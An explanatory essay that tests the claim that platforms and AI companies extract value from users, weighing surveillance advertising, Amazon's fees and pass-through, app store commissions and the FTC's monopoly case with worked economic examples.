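# Are AI Systems and Digital Platforms Built to Extract Value from Their Users?

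## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

Search engines, social networks, online marketplaces and AI chatbots make money by selling advertising, taking a share of other firms' sales or charging subscriptions, and most collect data about their users. Since the late 2010s, some economists, lawyers and campaigners have argued that much of this income comes from controlling things people cannot easily avoid, and too little from making things people want. They usually call this extraction. The bluntest version of the claim is that these products exist mainly to watch and tax their users.

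The economist Mariana Mazzucato made an early version of the argument in a 2019 commentary on digital feudalism for Project Syndicate. She compared platform companies with seventeenth-century landowners, who grew richer as land prices rose, and with the robber barons who profited from scarce oil. In her account, the platform companies control search and online shopping. She granted that everyone benefits "immensely" from services such as Google search, but objected that nobody had agreed to have their behavior "cataloged, shaped, and sold", and that taxpayers had paid for the underlying technologies, from the internet to GPS. She was not concerned about size itself, because she saw no reason to expect many smaller Googles to behave better.

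Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who advised the Biden White House on competition, set out the claim in a 2025 book. *An Excerpt from The Age of Extraction* defines wealth extraction as the ability to take money from everyone else by being essential and unavoidable. In an interview with Cox (2025), *How Corporations Trap Us Inside 'Convenience Cocoons'*, Wu defined it more exactly as the power to get more out of people than they would willingly pay in a competitive market, whether in money, data, attention or time. His example is a ten-dollar bottle of water that the buyer resents but buys anyway. Wu does not object to business in general. In conversation with Lichtenberg (2025), in *Why the economy has that 'weird feeling of something you like getting worse'*, he contrasted firms that build a good product with firms that look for power over someone and use it.

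Reviewing the book in the Washington Monthly, Kainoa Lowman complained that Wu's case against the platforms rests almost wholly on Amazon and its merchants, with little data to support his larger story about inequality. Kim (2026), in *Tim Wu, The Age of Extraction*, thought ordinary users got too little attention. An argument about merchants needs a further step before it applies to shoppers.

Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) apply the charge to AI in *Artificial Power*, written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. They argue that AI is mostly "used on us, not by us". They think the right question is whether OpenAI's power, which is tied to Microsoft's, is good for society, not whether ChatGPT is useful. Asking satisfied customers would not settle this, because many of the people in question never chose the product; a bank, an employer or a court chose it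 and applied it to them.

### What "surveillance" and "tax" mean here

In this debate, surveillance means collecting data about what people do, often as a condition of using a product, for purposes the product's owner chooses. Mazzucato borrowed her version from Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School, who treats records of behavior as a raw material for profit. Brennan and colleagues extend the word to "surveillance pricing", in which a seller sets individual prices from data about the buyer, and to police and military uses. These practices affect people very differently. A shop that logs purchases to restock its shelves and a police force that searches a database of faces both collect data, so the label alone does not show whether anyone is worse off.

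"Tax" is the looser word. A private company cannot levy a tax in the legal sense, so critics use the term for a burden that people have no practical way to avoid. They apply it to three quite different burdens.

In one sense, a "tax" is a fee for access. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic, uses the word this way in Pluralistic's *The whole economy pays the Amazon tax* (2026), about the fees that merchants pay to reach Amazon's customers. He thinks the word fits because affluent households have prepaid for Amazon's delivery and start their shopping there, so merchants cannot afford to leave. Davis, writing from the political right in a Fox News opinion piece, also objects to these fees and calls them a tollbooth. Merchants pay this platform tax first, and shoppers pay it only to the extent that merchants raise their prices, which economists call pass-through.

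Critics also speak of a tax when users lose attention or quality, though users are never billed for these losses. *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents*, by Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato, describes shoppers who rely on Amazon's ranking and may keep clicking the top results after the company has given those places to inferior products whose sellers paid for them. Shoppers who do so waste time and make worse purchases, and no company records these losses in its accounts.

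Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, means something else again. On his TeachPrivacy blog he argues that AI's costs "operate as a tax on society" because AI companies leave other people to bear them. Economists call such costs externalities. His list has six kinds:

- electricity, water and other physical resources
- personal data that companies scrape from the web for training
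- creative work that they take in the same way
- the lost livelihoods of people whom AI displaces
- the labor of cleaning up, for example at journals that drown in machine-written submissions
- direct harm, such as deepfakes

Solove grants that AI has many beneficial uses. His complaint is that investors' cash and unpaid costs together hide which uses are worth having.

The items on that list differ in who gains from them. When an illustrator loses commissions to a cheaper machine, the buyer of the illustration gains at least part of what the illustrator loses, but nobody gains from a depleted water supply. Electricity is perhaps the clearest case of a cost that outsiders pay. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* explains that a utility offers a data center a discount to win its business and may then raise rates for its other customers to make up the difference. The utility also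 builds new capacity for the data center, whose minimum contract runs for about two years on average. If the data center leaves, households can end up paying for the unused plant, including households that have never used a chatbot. Indiana also exempts data centers from sales tax on equipment and energy, while residents pay 7% on their electricity.

### Rent, two-sided platforms and consumer surplus

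Economic rent is income above what a supplier would need to keep providing a good or service under competition. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly illustrates it with a patented drug in *Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents* (2024). The drug's maker charges a high price while the patent lasts. When the patent expires, other companies start selling generic versions and the price drops. The size of the drop shows how much of the old price was rent.

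Patents also show that rent is not always an abuse, since governments grant them to encourage research. In *Mapping modern economic rents*, Mazzucato, Ryan-Collins and Gouzoulis (2023) separate "good" rents, which innovation and growth depend on, from "bad" ones, which contribute to stagnation and inequality. They add that scholars have paid little attention to telling the two apart.

How much rent a company earns also depends on what its earnings are compared with. Wu compares what people pay with what they would pay in a competitive market. Mazzucato and Josh Ryan-Collins, in a definition that O'Reilly quotes, compare a firm's reward with its contribution to creating value. By that measure, a firm that built on publicly funded research may collect rent even where it has rivals, because others made part of the contribution. Economists can estimate a competitive price from costs or from what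 happens when a rival enters, but dividing up the credit for a publicly funded technology such as GPS is much harder. Defining value by price creates the opposite problem, as an essay at Evonomics points out, because whoever earns a lot must then have created a lot, which rules out extraction by definition. A usable definition between these two is that value extraction means gaining money, data or attention through control over people's options rather than by making something they value more.

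Many of the companies in dispute run two-sided platforms, which are businesses that serve two groups who need each other, such as shoppers and sellers, and set terms for both. Wu traces the form back to the Greek agora and credits the French economist Jean Tirole with popularizing the talk of "sides". Because each group comes for the sake of the other, the operator often charges one of them little or nothing, as bars do on ladies' night. De Bijl, in *Externalities in the attention economy*, a blog post for the Dutch competition authority, dates the advertising-funded version to at least 1833, when the *New York Sun* sold for a penny and made most of its money from advertisers. So the fact that a search engine is free to users and funded by advertisers proves neither generosity nor exploitation. Users may still give something up when the price is zero. Peitz (2024) lists what viewers give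 in return for content: a subscription or a price per view, exposure to advertising, or their data.

Consumer surplus is the most a person would pay for something, minus what they do pay. Suppose a user values a service at $20 and pays $5 for it, and the supplier's cost is $3, including the return it needs to stay in business. The user gains $15 and the supplier gains $2, so profit alone does not show that users lose. If competition would have pushed the price down to $3, the supplier's $2 is rent, and by Wu's definition the supplier has extracted it, even though the user still gains $15 from the same sale.

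If the price rises to $18, the owner gains $15 and the user only $2, but the user is still better off buying than going without. The user loses outright only if the price and the service's other burdens together exceed $20. Advertising and data collection could add enough to cause this. For example, a user who pays $5 and also bears $16 worth of distraction and exposure loses $1. But anyone who argues this has to explain why such a user stays, and each possible explanation needs its own evidence. The user may not notice the harm, may find the habit hard to break, or may have friends who are all on the same network.

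### Four versions of the claim

Talk of extraction often runs four claims together. A reader can accept any one of them and reject the rest.

The design claim is that owners built the product in order to extract. Wu makes it when he calls the platforms convenient but "designed to be some of history's most advanced tools for extracting wealth". The most direct evidence is internal documents, such as memos, experiments, and the targets managers set for product teams, which sometimes become public through lawsuits. California's attorney general obtained internal Amazon memos in a price-fixing case, and Doctorow takes them as confirmation that the company pushes prices up across the economy. Documents that one side picks for a lawsuit give a partial view, and they are better evidence of what managers wanted than of what happened to buyers. Wu's own history of the platforms also complicates his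 use of "designed". As Lowman and Kim both summarize it, platforms begin by helping others to trade and turn to extraction once those others depend on them. If so, extraction came from later decisions about fees and rankings, and the most relevant documents date from those decisions. O'Reilly traces the turn to financial markets that punish companies for any slowdown in growth, an explanation that requires no bad intentions at the start.

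Company accounts are the natural evidence for the revenue claim, that most of a product's income comes from extraction. *Attention Capitalism* (Newman, 2026) reports that Meta and X get about 90% of their revenue from selling users' attention to advertisers, and Google 75%. Newman, a law professor at the University of Memphis, treats all such sales as extractive. Under the narrower definition, the accounts only partly answer the question. The *New York Sun* also sold its readers' attention, but that alone did not give the paper control over anyone's options. The revenue claim therefore also requires evidence of how much advertising revenue depends on users or advertisers having no alternative.

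The distribution claim is that owners gain more than users do. Testing it requires comparing the owner's profit with the users' benefit, or consumer surplus, which economists have to estimate because no company reports it. The totals can mislead in either direction. If 100 million people each bought the $5 service in the example, they would gain $1.5 billion together and the owner would gain $200 million. Users would get most of the benefit, but a small group of shareholders would still become very rich. Wu's fear of a two-class economy could therefore be justified even if the distribution claim is false.

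AI companies present a different difficulty for the claim, because a firm that sells below cost is subsidizing its users, at least for a while. Using figures from 2024 and early 2025, Brennan and colleagues described firms that lost money on every user they gained, though revenue has grown a great deal since. The institute responds by pointing to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out the computers and collect a fee on each query whether or not the chatbot company makes a profit. But a gain for these companies doesn't show that users lose.

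The harm claim is that users end up worse off than they would be without the product. Testing it requires comparing the product with an available alternative, and the result can depend heavily on which one. O'Reilly and his colleagues found that the most-clicked sponsored products on Amazon were 17% more expensive, and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own measures of quality, price and popularity. This is good evidence that shoppers could do better on the same website, but not that they would do better if Amazon did not exist. Suppose that a rival to the $5 service would leave its user with a gain of $17. A user who stays with the $5 service is then $2 worse off than with the rival, but $15 better off than with no service at all. Mazzucato's comparison is even more demanding, because she measures today's platforms against publicly governed ones, most of which nobody has built yet.

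Consumer surplus does not measure how AI affects people when others use it on them. A job applicant whom a program rejects, for example, has bought nothing. The program's effect on the applicant depends on how the employer would have decided without it, regardless of how satisfied the seller's customers are.

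## How personal data becomes advertising income

Google and Meta get most of their revenue from advertisers, so any value they extract from users comes mainly through advertising. It therefore matters how an ad earns money and how much of that money depends on knowing who sees the ad.

### From a page view to a payment

The simplest form of targeted advertising involves a person browsing the web, a website publisher, and an advertising network that places ads on many publishers' sites. *Personal Data Processing for Behavioural Targeting* (2025), a legal paper whose text dates from about 2015, describes how the network tracks the person across those sites. The network stores a cookie, a small text file, on the person's computer and uses it to recognize that computer on every site where it serves ads. This is called a third-party cookie because it comes from a company other than the site the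 person chose to visit. The network usually sets it through a third-party tracker, which is another company's code in a site or app that reports what users do there. Visiting one popular website can leave dozens of these cookies on a computer. Data collection continues even if the person deletes them, because some companies recognize a device by its combination of settings, and Google and Meta have their own records of what people search for and post. Televisions and cars now supply similar data.

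The network uses these records to infer what the person might want. Someone whose history suggests a taste for wine can then see wine ads anywhere on the web. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025), also an older text, contrasts this with contextual advertising, in which a wine seller buys space on pages about wine. A network that recognizes a wine magazine's reader can reach that person on a small, unknown site where ad space is cheaper, so the magazine may lose the ad sale.

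The network then has to choose an ad. Advertisers often pay only when someone clicks, so a high bid is worth little if nobody is likely to click. As the page loads, software estimates the chance that this particular person will click each ad, and an automated auction ranks the bids by what they should bring in:

> expected income per view = bid per click × predicted probability of a click

Suppose an advertiser bids $1 a click. If 1% of viewers click, 1,000 views bring in $10. If better data lets the network find viewers who click 2% of the time, the same 1,000 views bring in $20, with no change in the bid or the number of ads. A lower bid can also beat a higher one. A rival's $2 bid for an ad that 0.4% of viewers would click is worth 0.8 cents a view, so it loses to the $1 bid at a 1% click rate, which is worth 1 cent a view.

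The $20 figure is correct only if the winner pays its whole bid. Some auctions charge the winner only what it takes to beat the runner-up, which in this example is 0.8 cents a view. If the data doubles the winner's click rate and leaves the runner-up's unchanged, the winner still pays 0.8 cents a view and keeps the gain. The owner of the ad space gains when the data leads several bidders to bid more, so better prediction is worth most to the owner when many advertisers want to reach the same person.

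The network takes a cut of the payment for ads on other publishers' sites and passes the rest to the publisher. Google keeps the whole payment for ads on its own search page. Amazon runs a similar auction for places in its search results, and some chatbots now carry ads too.

Actual click rates are much lower than 1%. *Tracking Walls, Take-It-Or-Leave-It Choices, the GDPR, and the ePrivacy Regulation* (2025) cites a 2017 figure of 0.05% as the average for display ads. At that rate, 1,000 views at $1 a click would bring in 50 cents. A network that doubled the rate would double its income, though still only one view in 1,000 would lead to a click.

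### Zuboff's argument

Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) sets out the best-known theory of this business. She begins with the early Google, which logged people's searches to improve its search engine, so users got something back for their data. In a 1998 paper quoted in Current Affairs' *Putting the 'Capitalism' in 'Surveillance Capitalism'*, Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, warned that ad-funded search engines would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". They adopted advertising anyway under pressure from investors, and Google began to collect data for the advertisers' benefit as well.

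Zuboff calls the data that serves this second purpose behavioral surplus. Machine learning turns it into "prediction products", which companies trade on "behavioral futures markets". In the auction described above, the estimated click probability would be the prediction product, and advertisers bet on it when they bid.

Zuboff's theory then moves from predicting behavior to shaping it. A company that sells predictions does better when they come true, and it can help them come true by pushing people toward the predicted act. In her account, companies therefore first gather as much data as they can, then draw it from more varied sources, and finally intervene to change people's behavior. The phone game Pokémon Go, for example, steered players toward sponsored places such as Starbucks. Zuboff (2022), in *Surveillance capitalism or democracy*, counts Donald Trump's 2016 campaign as a case of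 "remote behavioral actuation".

If she is right, the usual remedies will fail. She compares asking Google to protect privacy to asking Henry Ford to build each Model T by hand, a line quoted in *Capitalism's New Clothes* by the technology critic Evgeny Morozov (2019). In her view, breaking up the large companies would only produce more surveillance capitalists.

A reviewer in The New Atlantis objected that Zuboff largely ignores the benefits these companies provide. Those benefits do not fully answer her complaint, because part of it is about how companies treat people. In *Exploitation in the Platform Age*, Susser gives the example of a thirsty hiker in a desert who buys a bottle of water for $1,000. The hiker survives and so arguably gains more than the seller, but the seller has still used the hiker's desperation for profit. Susser counts an exchange as wrongful exploitation if it takes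 advantage of someone in an unfair or degrading way. Zuboff's charge is closer to degradation, since she objects to companies turning people's lives into data for the sake of "others' improved control of us". The strength of that charge depends largely on how much control the companies actually have.

### Is it the data, or the monopoly?

Morozov thinks Zuboff mistakes data collection, a tactic, for the companies' motive. In his simpler theory, technology companies want long-term profits, as all companies do, and they pursue them by outgrowing rivals, pushing costs onto others, using political influence and, where it helps, collecting data. His main counterexample is Uber, which lost billions of dollars a year and did not depend on advertising. He thinks its investors funded it for the chance to defeat competitors. Amazon uses data from its Kindle readers both to suggest books and to sell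 ads, so it does both of the things Zuboff separates, improving a service and exploiting a surplus. He also finds her account circular, since she holds that companies practice surveillance capitalism because surveillance capitalism requires it.

The two theories make different predictions. If profit is the motive, Google should be willing to shift from targeted ads to cloud computing or AI once those pay better. Advertising made up 87% of Google's revenue in 2017, according to a figure Susser quotes, and Newman reports a later share of 75%. The decline fits Morozov's account more easily, though Google can diversify and still treat users of its ad-funded services badly.

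Morozov also noticed that the better capitalism Zuboff hoped for, modeled on Apple, would collect personal data too. He concludes that her real objection is to manipulation. Her case therefore depends heavily on the evidence that manipulation works, which Cory Doctorow challenges in *How to destroy surveillance capitalism?* (2020). He points out that critics who distrust everything else technology companies say about themselves believe their sales pitches to advertisers. Large ad sales could instead reflect a popular delusion among the buyers, or monopoly control over the places where anyone can advertise.

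Doctorow argues that most of what looks like mind control has more ordinary explanations. Diaper companies have always advertised around maternity wards, and online data lets them find new parents in many more places. Fraudulent payday lenders can likewise find people desperate enough to listen. A dominant company can also mislead people without having to persuade them. If Google, which by his figure handled more than 86% of web searches, ranks a wrong length for the Brooklyn Bridge at the top, many people will believe it.

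He still considers surveillance dangerous, because files on individuals can be used to silence opponents. But he blames monopoly for it, and in his summary for Boing Boing (2020) he called for antimonopoly enforcement, the kind of remedy Zuboff expects to fail.

The arithmetic of the auction supports Doctorow's point that the industry's size is poor evidence that it controls anyone, since an owner can profit greatly from slightly better guesses about who will click. His payday-loan example counts against him, however, because an ad that reaches a desperate person at the worst moment can do serious harm without overpowering anyone's will. Monopoly also does not fully explain the tracking, since many of the companies that place cookies on a popular website are not monopolists. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2020), in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, answered that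 both surveillance and monopoly were to blame, which seems right.

### What tracking adds to ad income

The best measurements come from an experiment Google ran to test a plan it later abandoned. The plan was to remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser and replace them with Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools that moved profiling and ad selection from remote servers to the user's own browser. Google randomly assigned some Chrome users to keep their cookies, lose them, or have Privacy Sandbox instead. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority oversaw the experiment.

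*Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?* (Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi, 2025) analyzed more than 200 million ad views across over 5,000 publishers. Publishers lost 29.1% of their revenue on users without third-party cookies, and Privacy Sandbox recovered only 4.2% of that loss. The later version in the journal PNAS put the loss at about 35%, and at about 66% in the European Union, according to Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?*. The British regulator found a similar fall of around 30% in revenue per view, even with Privacy Sandbox available, according to PPC Land's *CMA reveals significant revenue decline in Privacy Sandbox testing results*.

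Google's Privacy Sandbox may have done badly partly because few companies had adopted it and because it made ads load more slowly. Google dropped its cookie plan in April 2025, and 75% of websites still use persistent third-party cookies, according to *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (2026).

Older estimates vary widely. In a randomized test that Google ran in 2019, news publishers lost an average of 62% of their revenue without cookies. That same year, Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti used records from one large publisher with several sites to estimate that a cookie added only about 4% to revenue. Users weren't randomly assigned, so the researchers had to adjust for every relevant difference between those with and without cookies, which is hard. The randomized results from Google and from Gu and colleagues deserve more weight, although both have ties to the industry. Google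 was testing its own business, and the Center for Industry Self-Regulation helped fund Gu and colleagues. Random assignment makes it harder for a funder to bias the result, but a funder can still choose which question is studied.

A bigger problem with reading the 35% as the cost of banning tracking is that very few people lost their cookies. Slides by Johnson, one of the three researchers, put the Privacy Sandbox group at 0.75%. Advertisers who wanted trackable viewers could easily spend their money on everyone else. A general ban would remove that option. The experiment cannot show whether some of the money would then return to the sites that had lost it, or move to Google and Meta, which have their own data, and leave independent publishers with even less.

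It also measured income on publishers' websites, not the platforms' own income. Someone who searches for "running shoes" has told the advertiser most of what it needs to know, with or without a profile. Even outside search, data about the individual is only part of what makes targeting work. *The Privacy-Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization* (Mosaffa and Rafieian, 2026) found that targeting without any user-level data raised the click rate by 20.44%. Location data helped when the advertiser knew little about a user's past behavior, but a long history could replace it. A company that already has such a history may earn little extra income by also collecting location, while exposing users a good deal more.

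### Do targeted ads change what people buy?

Advertisers want customers, though a click alone is worth something to the network. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago describes an experiment on ads with and without "offsite data", meaning records of what people do outside the platform that shows the ad. Six months later, ads aimed at likely buyers had produced substantially more long-term customers per dollar than ads aimed at likely clickers. Advertisers in groceries, retail and online shopping all benefited from the offsite data. So advertisers get at least some real benefit for their money, contrary to Doctorow's suggestion that they might be buying a delusion.

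Kobayashi, Johnson and Gu (2024), in *Privacy-Enhanced versus Traditional Retargeting*, used data on more than 2,000 advertisers to study ads that follow people who have already shown interest in a product. Privacy Sandbox kept nearly half of these ads' performance, according to PPC Land's *Privacy-enhanced retargeting recovers nearly half of ad performance, study finds*. Its 4% in the publisher study is much lower, but that figure measures how much publishers earned from all their ads, not how well one kind of ad worked for advertisers.

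Other studies measure what people say they would buy. Goldfarb and Tucker (2011) compared 9,596 ad campaigns before and after a change in European privacy rules and estimated that ads became about 65% less effective at raising stated purchase intent. That result is old and measures intentions rather than purchases. In *Privacy settings and ad perception* (2026), users found Privacy Sandbox ads less relevant than cookie-based ones and were less inclined to buy, yet they did not feel better protected. If tracking makes ads more relevant, users get some benefit from it, which the bluntest version of the extraction claim leaves out.

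None of these results shows anything like the control over behavior that Zuboff describes. They also don't separate finding a willing buyer from persuading a reluctant one. Advertisers have little reason to care which one they paid for, though users might care very much.

### Why personal data may be too cheap

People say they value privacy, but most hand over their data for little or nothing. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) offers one explanation. One person's data also reveals things about similar or connected people, so once others have shared theirs, a person has less left to protect and will accept a lower price. Many economists have instead concluded that people do not value privacy much, and defenders of this system often argue from the same behavior.

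The paper illustrates this with a platform that has two users. Full information about either user is worth 1 to the platform. The first user values her privacy at one-half, so the platform can offer her a price that both sides prefer to no sale. If the two users are almost perfectly alike, the platform can also learn nearly everything about the second user from the first user's data. Even if the second user values her privacy highly, refusing to sell would protect almost nothing, so she accepts a price close to zero. Her sale exposes the first user in the same way, so the platform gets both users' data for almost nothing.

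Whether this is wasteful depends on what the users lose. The model measures leaked information by how much the data reduces the platform's error in predicting a user, and multiplies it by that user's value of privacy, *v*. The total gain to everyone is then:

> sum over all users of (1 − *v*) × information leaked about that user

Payments don't affect the total, because the users receive what the platform pays. Suppose the second user's *v* is 3 and the platform learns everything about both users. The first user contributes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the second contributes 1 − 3 = −2, so the total is −1.5. The platform gains 2 and the users together lose 3.5, even though each of them agreed to the sale. If the second user's *v* were 0.8, the total would be a gain of 0.7, but the platform would still get all the benefit and the users would bear a loss of 1.3 without compensation. That case would support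 both the distribution claim and the harm claim described earlier, even though society as a whole gained.

Data from some users can reveal information about many others. VoxEU's *Can we have too much data* recounts how Cambridge Analytica inferred detailed information about more than 50 million people after about 270,000 Facebook users installed a personality app. The other users had not agreed to anything.

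In this model, competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest an intermediary that would remove whatever a user's data reveals about other people before the platform receives it. They also show that shutting down the data market can leave people better off if enough of those exposed value their privacy highly. These results are theoretical, and nobody has yet measured how many such people there are. Measuring this is difficult because, as in the model, the prices people accept for their data don't reflect how much they value privacy.

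The usual reply is that users are compensated, because advertising funds services they would otherwise have to pay for. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association that Susser quotes, calls data-driven advertising the "linchpin" of free and low-cost content. Garrett Johnson, a researcher on the Chrome experiment, told Boston University that he leans toward accepting cookies because this helps publishers he cares about at what he sees as "little personal risk".

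This argument supports advertising more strongly than it supports tracking. The *New York Sun* and, later, commercial radio relied on ads without tracking individuals. In the Chrome experiment, publishers still earned roughly two-thirds as much from users without third-party cookies. Losing the other third could still make a small site close or put up a paywall, which would hurt readers who cannot afford to subscribe.

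*Too Much Data* already counts a free service as part of the price that the platform pays for data, so offering one does not remove the problem. The service may still be worth less than the privacy that users and other people lose. Johnson's reasoning shows how this can happen, since someone who considers only their own risk in accepting a cookie ignores what it reveals about everyone else.

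## Marketplace fees and paid placement

An online marketplace can charge a merchant several times for one sale. It may take a commission when the product sells, a fee for each click on an ad that puts the product near the top of the search results, and fees for storing and delivering it. Merchants pay these charges, but shoppers may also lose out, depending on how much the charges raise prices and whether paid placement makes better products harder to find.

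### What Amazon takes from a sale

The take rate is the share of a sale that the platform keeps in commissions, advertising and other fees. *Amazon Is Expanding Its Monopoly* (Knox and Milani, 2026) estimates that Amazon now keeps an average of 47% of each sale by an independent merchant in the United States, up from 41% in 2022, and that the total for 2025 was $151 billion. Knox and Milani derived these figures from Amazon's annual reports and their own research. Both work for the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns against Amazon's power, and they wrote to officials who are suing the company, arguing for structural remedies.

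The 47% combines two kinds of charge. On a $100 sale, about $23 goes to Amazon's commission and ads, which pay for listing the product and making it visible. Most of the other $24 pays for storage, packing and delivery. A merchant who left Amazon would save the $23 but would still have to ship the goods, so calling the whole $47 a platform tax would be misleading. In 2022 the two parts were about $20 and $21, so each accounts for roughly half of the increase since then.

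Some of the delivery charge may still be rent, because merchants are not entirely free to use another carrier. Losing the Prime badge, which marks products that qualify for Amazon's subscription delivery, can devastate a merchant's sales. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer-protection law, alleges that Amazon requires merchants to use its delivery service to get the badge. One program lets merchants handle their own shipping and keep the badge, but according to Knox and Milani, Amazon has tightened its requirements so much that most merchants find it unworkable or too risky. If merchants need the badge, Amazon can charge more for delivery than a rival carrier could.

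Whether it does so is harder to establish. Amazon's fee for shipping a small one-pound package worth more than $50 rose about 16%, from $3.65 in 2025 to $4.22 in 2026. Higher wages or fuel costs could explain part of that increase. A better test would compare Amazon's fee with a rival's price for equally fast delivery. Knox and Milani instead compare the $109 billion cost of Amazon's logistics network with its $172 billion of worldwide revenue from services to merchants, and conclude that Amazon can ship its own products essentially for free. But that revenue also includes payments for services other than delivery, so delivery fees alone may not exceed delivery costs.

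The charge for being visible is closer to what critics mean by a tax. Knox and Milani blame its rise on advertising, which now costs merchants close to $1.20 a click. If one click in ten leads to a sale, a merchant spends $12 on ads for each resulting sale. That is 4% of the price of a $300 vacuum cleaner but 80% of the price of a $15 phone case, so an average take rate can hide large differences between merchants.

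### Who bears a commission

A merchant who pays a commission may recover it by charging more. The share passed on to buyers, called pass-through, depends heavily on how much competition the merchant faces.

Suppose many merchants sell the same kettle. Each kettle costs them $20, including the return they need to stay in business, and competition keeps the price at $20. The marketplace then introduces a 30% commission. A merchant who still charges $20 keeps only $14 and loses money on every sale. The price has to rise until the merchant's 70% covers the cost:

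> price = cost ÷ (1 − commission rate) = $20 ÷ 0.7 = $28.57

The marketplace collects $8.57, the merchant still receives $20, and the buyer pays the whole commission.

A sole seller is in a different position, because its price was already well above its cost. Suppose that the number of buyers is *Q* = 100 − *P*, where *P* is the price in dollars, so each extra dollar loses one customer. If each sale costs the seller $20, its profit is (*P* − 20) × (100 − *P*), which is highest at a price of $60. With a 30% commission, its profit becomes (0.7*P* − 20) × (100 − *P*), and the best price rises only to $64.29, because a higher price would lose too many customers. The marketplace collects $19.29 on each sale. Buyers pay $4.29 of this through the higher price, and the other $15 comes out of the seller's margin.

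If the product costs nothing to copy, as with an extra life in a phone game, the fee does not change the price. The seller was already charging $50, the price that maximizes its revenue, and that same price maximizes the 70% it keeps after the fee.

| Seller's position | Price without commission | Price with 30% commission | Buyer's share of the commission | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
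| Many competing sellers, cost $20 | $20.00 | $28.57 | $8.57 | $0 |
| Sole seller, cost $20 | $60.00 | $64.29 | $4.29 | $15.00 |
| Sole seller, no cost per copy | $50.00 | $50.00 | $0 | $15.00 |

Most real merchants fall between these cases. The marketplace can also gain less than sellers and buyers lose. In the middle row, the number of sales falls from 40 to fewer than 36. The seller loses about $707 in profit and buyers lose about $162 in consumer surplus, while the marketplace collects only $689. Nobody receives the remaining $180 or so, because some people who would have bought at $60 no longer do.

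These examples compare the commission with no commission, which is unfair to the marketplace because it costs money to run and brings merchants customers. If competition between marketplaces would have produced a 10% commission, the competing merchants would charge $22.22. Only the extra $6.35 that buyers pay at 30% would then fit the definition of extraction.

### Apple's and Google's app stores

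Apple and Google charge commissions on digital goods that people buy through phone apps. For years, the standard rate at both companies was 30%, with 15% for many smaller developers. Critics call this a toll because developers have had few ways to reach iPhone owners outside Apple's store. The companies reply that the commission pays for their stores, security checks and developer tools.

Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued both companies in 2020. Apple won most of its case in 2021, but the judge ordered it to let developers direct customers to other ways of paying. Apple then charged up to 27% on purchases made through links to those alternatives. In April 2025 the judge found Apple in contempt and barred it from taking any commission on those purchases. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December, but held that Apple could seek some payment. In the other case, a jury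 found in December 2023 that Google had an illegal monopoly, and an appeals court upheld the resulting order in July 2025. Google and Epic proposed a settlement in November 2025 that would cap many of Google's fees at 9% or 20%, depending on the purchase.

Lower commissions may not reduce app prices much. In 2025 the consultancy Analysis Group studied developers in the European Union whose commissions fell by about ten percentage points after Apple changed its terms to comply with a new competition law. The developers kept the same price or raised it on more than 90% of products. Apple paid for the study, which is a reason for caution, but the result matches the prediction in the last row of the table for a product that costs almost nothing to copy.

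The study also helps Apple less than it first appears to. If prices stay the same when the commission is cut, developers were paying the commission out of their own income. Users could still lose, because some developers will not make an app that earns them 70 cents on the dollar but would make it for 85 or 90 cents. The study can't measure that loss because it covers only the prices of existing apps.

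### The monopoly case against Amazon

Many merchants on Amazon sell physical goods in close competition, so they should pass a larger share of Amazon's fees on to shoppers through higher prices. Merchants might avoid those fees by selling at lower prices on a website that charges them less, but the FTC and a group of states allege that Amazon stops them from doing so.

In September 2023, the FTC and 17 states sued Amazon, accusing it of illegally maintaining two monopolies, one over online "superstores" and one over the services that marketplaces sell to merchants (FTC, *Complaint*, 2023). They argue that a rival needs many shoppers to attract merchants and many merchants to attract shoppers, and that Amazon keeps rivals from getting either. They object to this conduct rather than to Amazon's size as such.

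Until 2019, Amazon's contracts openly barred American merchants from charging less elsewhere. It dropped the rule after a senator called for antitrust scrutiny. The plaintiffs allege that it kept the same policy by other means. Its software searches the web for lower prices, and when it finds one, Amazon can remove the merchant's offer from the "Buy Box", the part of a product page with the "Add to Cart" and "Buy Now" buttons. Nearly 98% of Amazon's sales go through that box. Amazon can also push the product far down the search results, or threaten an especially important merchant with expulsion. The FTC quotes an internal admission that these tactics have a "punitive aspect".

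The kettle example shows how this could raise prices on websites that Amazon does not own. A merchant who pays Amazon 30% charges $28.57 on Amazon. On a rival site with a 10% commission, the merchant could charge $22.22, but might then lose the Buy Box and most of its Amazon sales. The merchant therefore has good reason to charge $28.57 on both sites, so a shopper on the rival site pays $6.35 more than they otherwise would. Rival marketplaces also have less reason to offer lower fees, since those fees no longer attract shoppers.

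Zulily, a retailer that has also sued Amazon, may be an example. According to Knox and Milani, half of the Zulily merchants who also sold on Amazon left Zulily within a year, and Zulily blamed Amazon for pressuring them to raise prices or leave. This is Zulily's own account of its decline, and the merchants could also have had other reasons to leave.

The plaintiffs make two further allegations about the products Amazon itself sells. One concerns an algorithm that copies rivals' price changes to the penny. A rival that cuts its price then earns less on each sale without winning new customers, so it learns not to cut prices. Jeff Wilke, who ran Amazon's consumer business, conceived the algorithm, and the plaintiffs say he meant to avoid a "perfectly competitive market". The practice is difficult to condemn because shoppers normally want a store to match lower prices.

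The other allegation concerns Project Nessie, a program that raised prices on products where Amazon expected other stores to follow, and kept them high if they did. The plaintiffs say this produced more than $1 billion in excess profit. If they are right, Nessie is a much clearer case of extraction, because shoppers paid more and got nothing extra.

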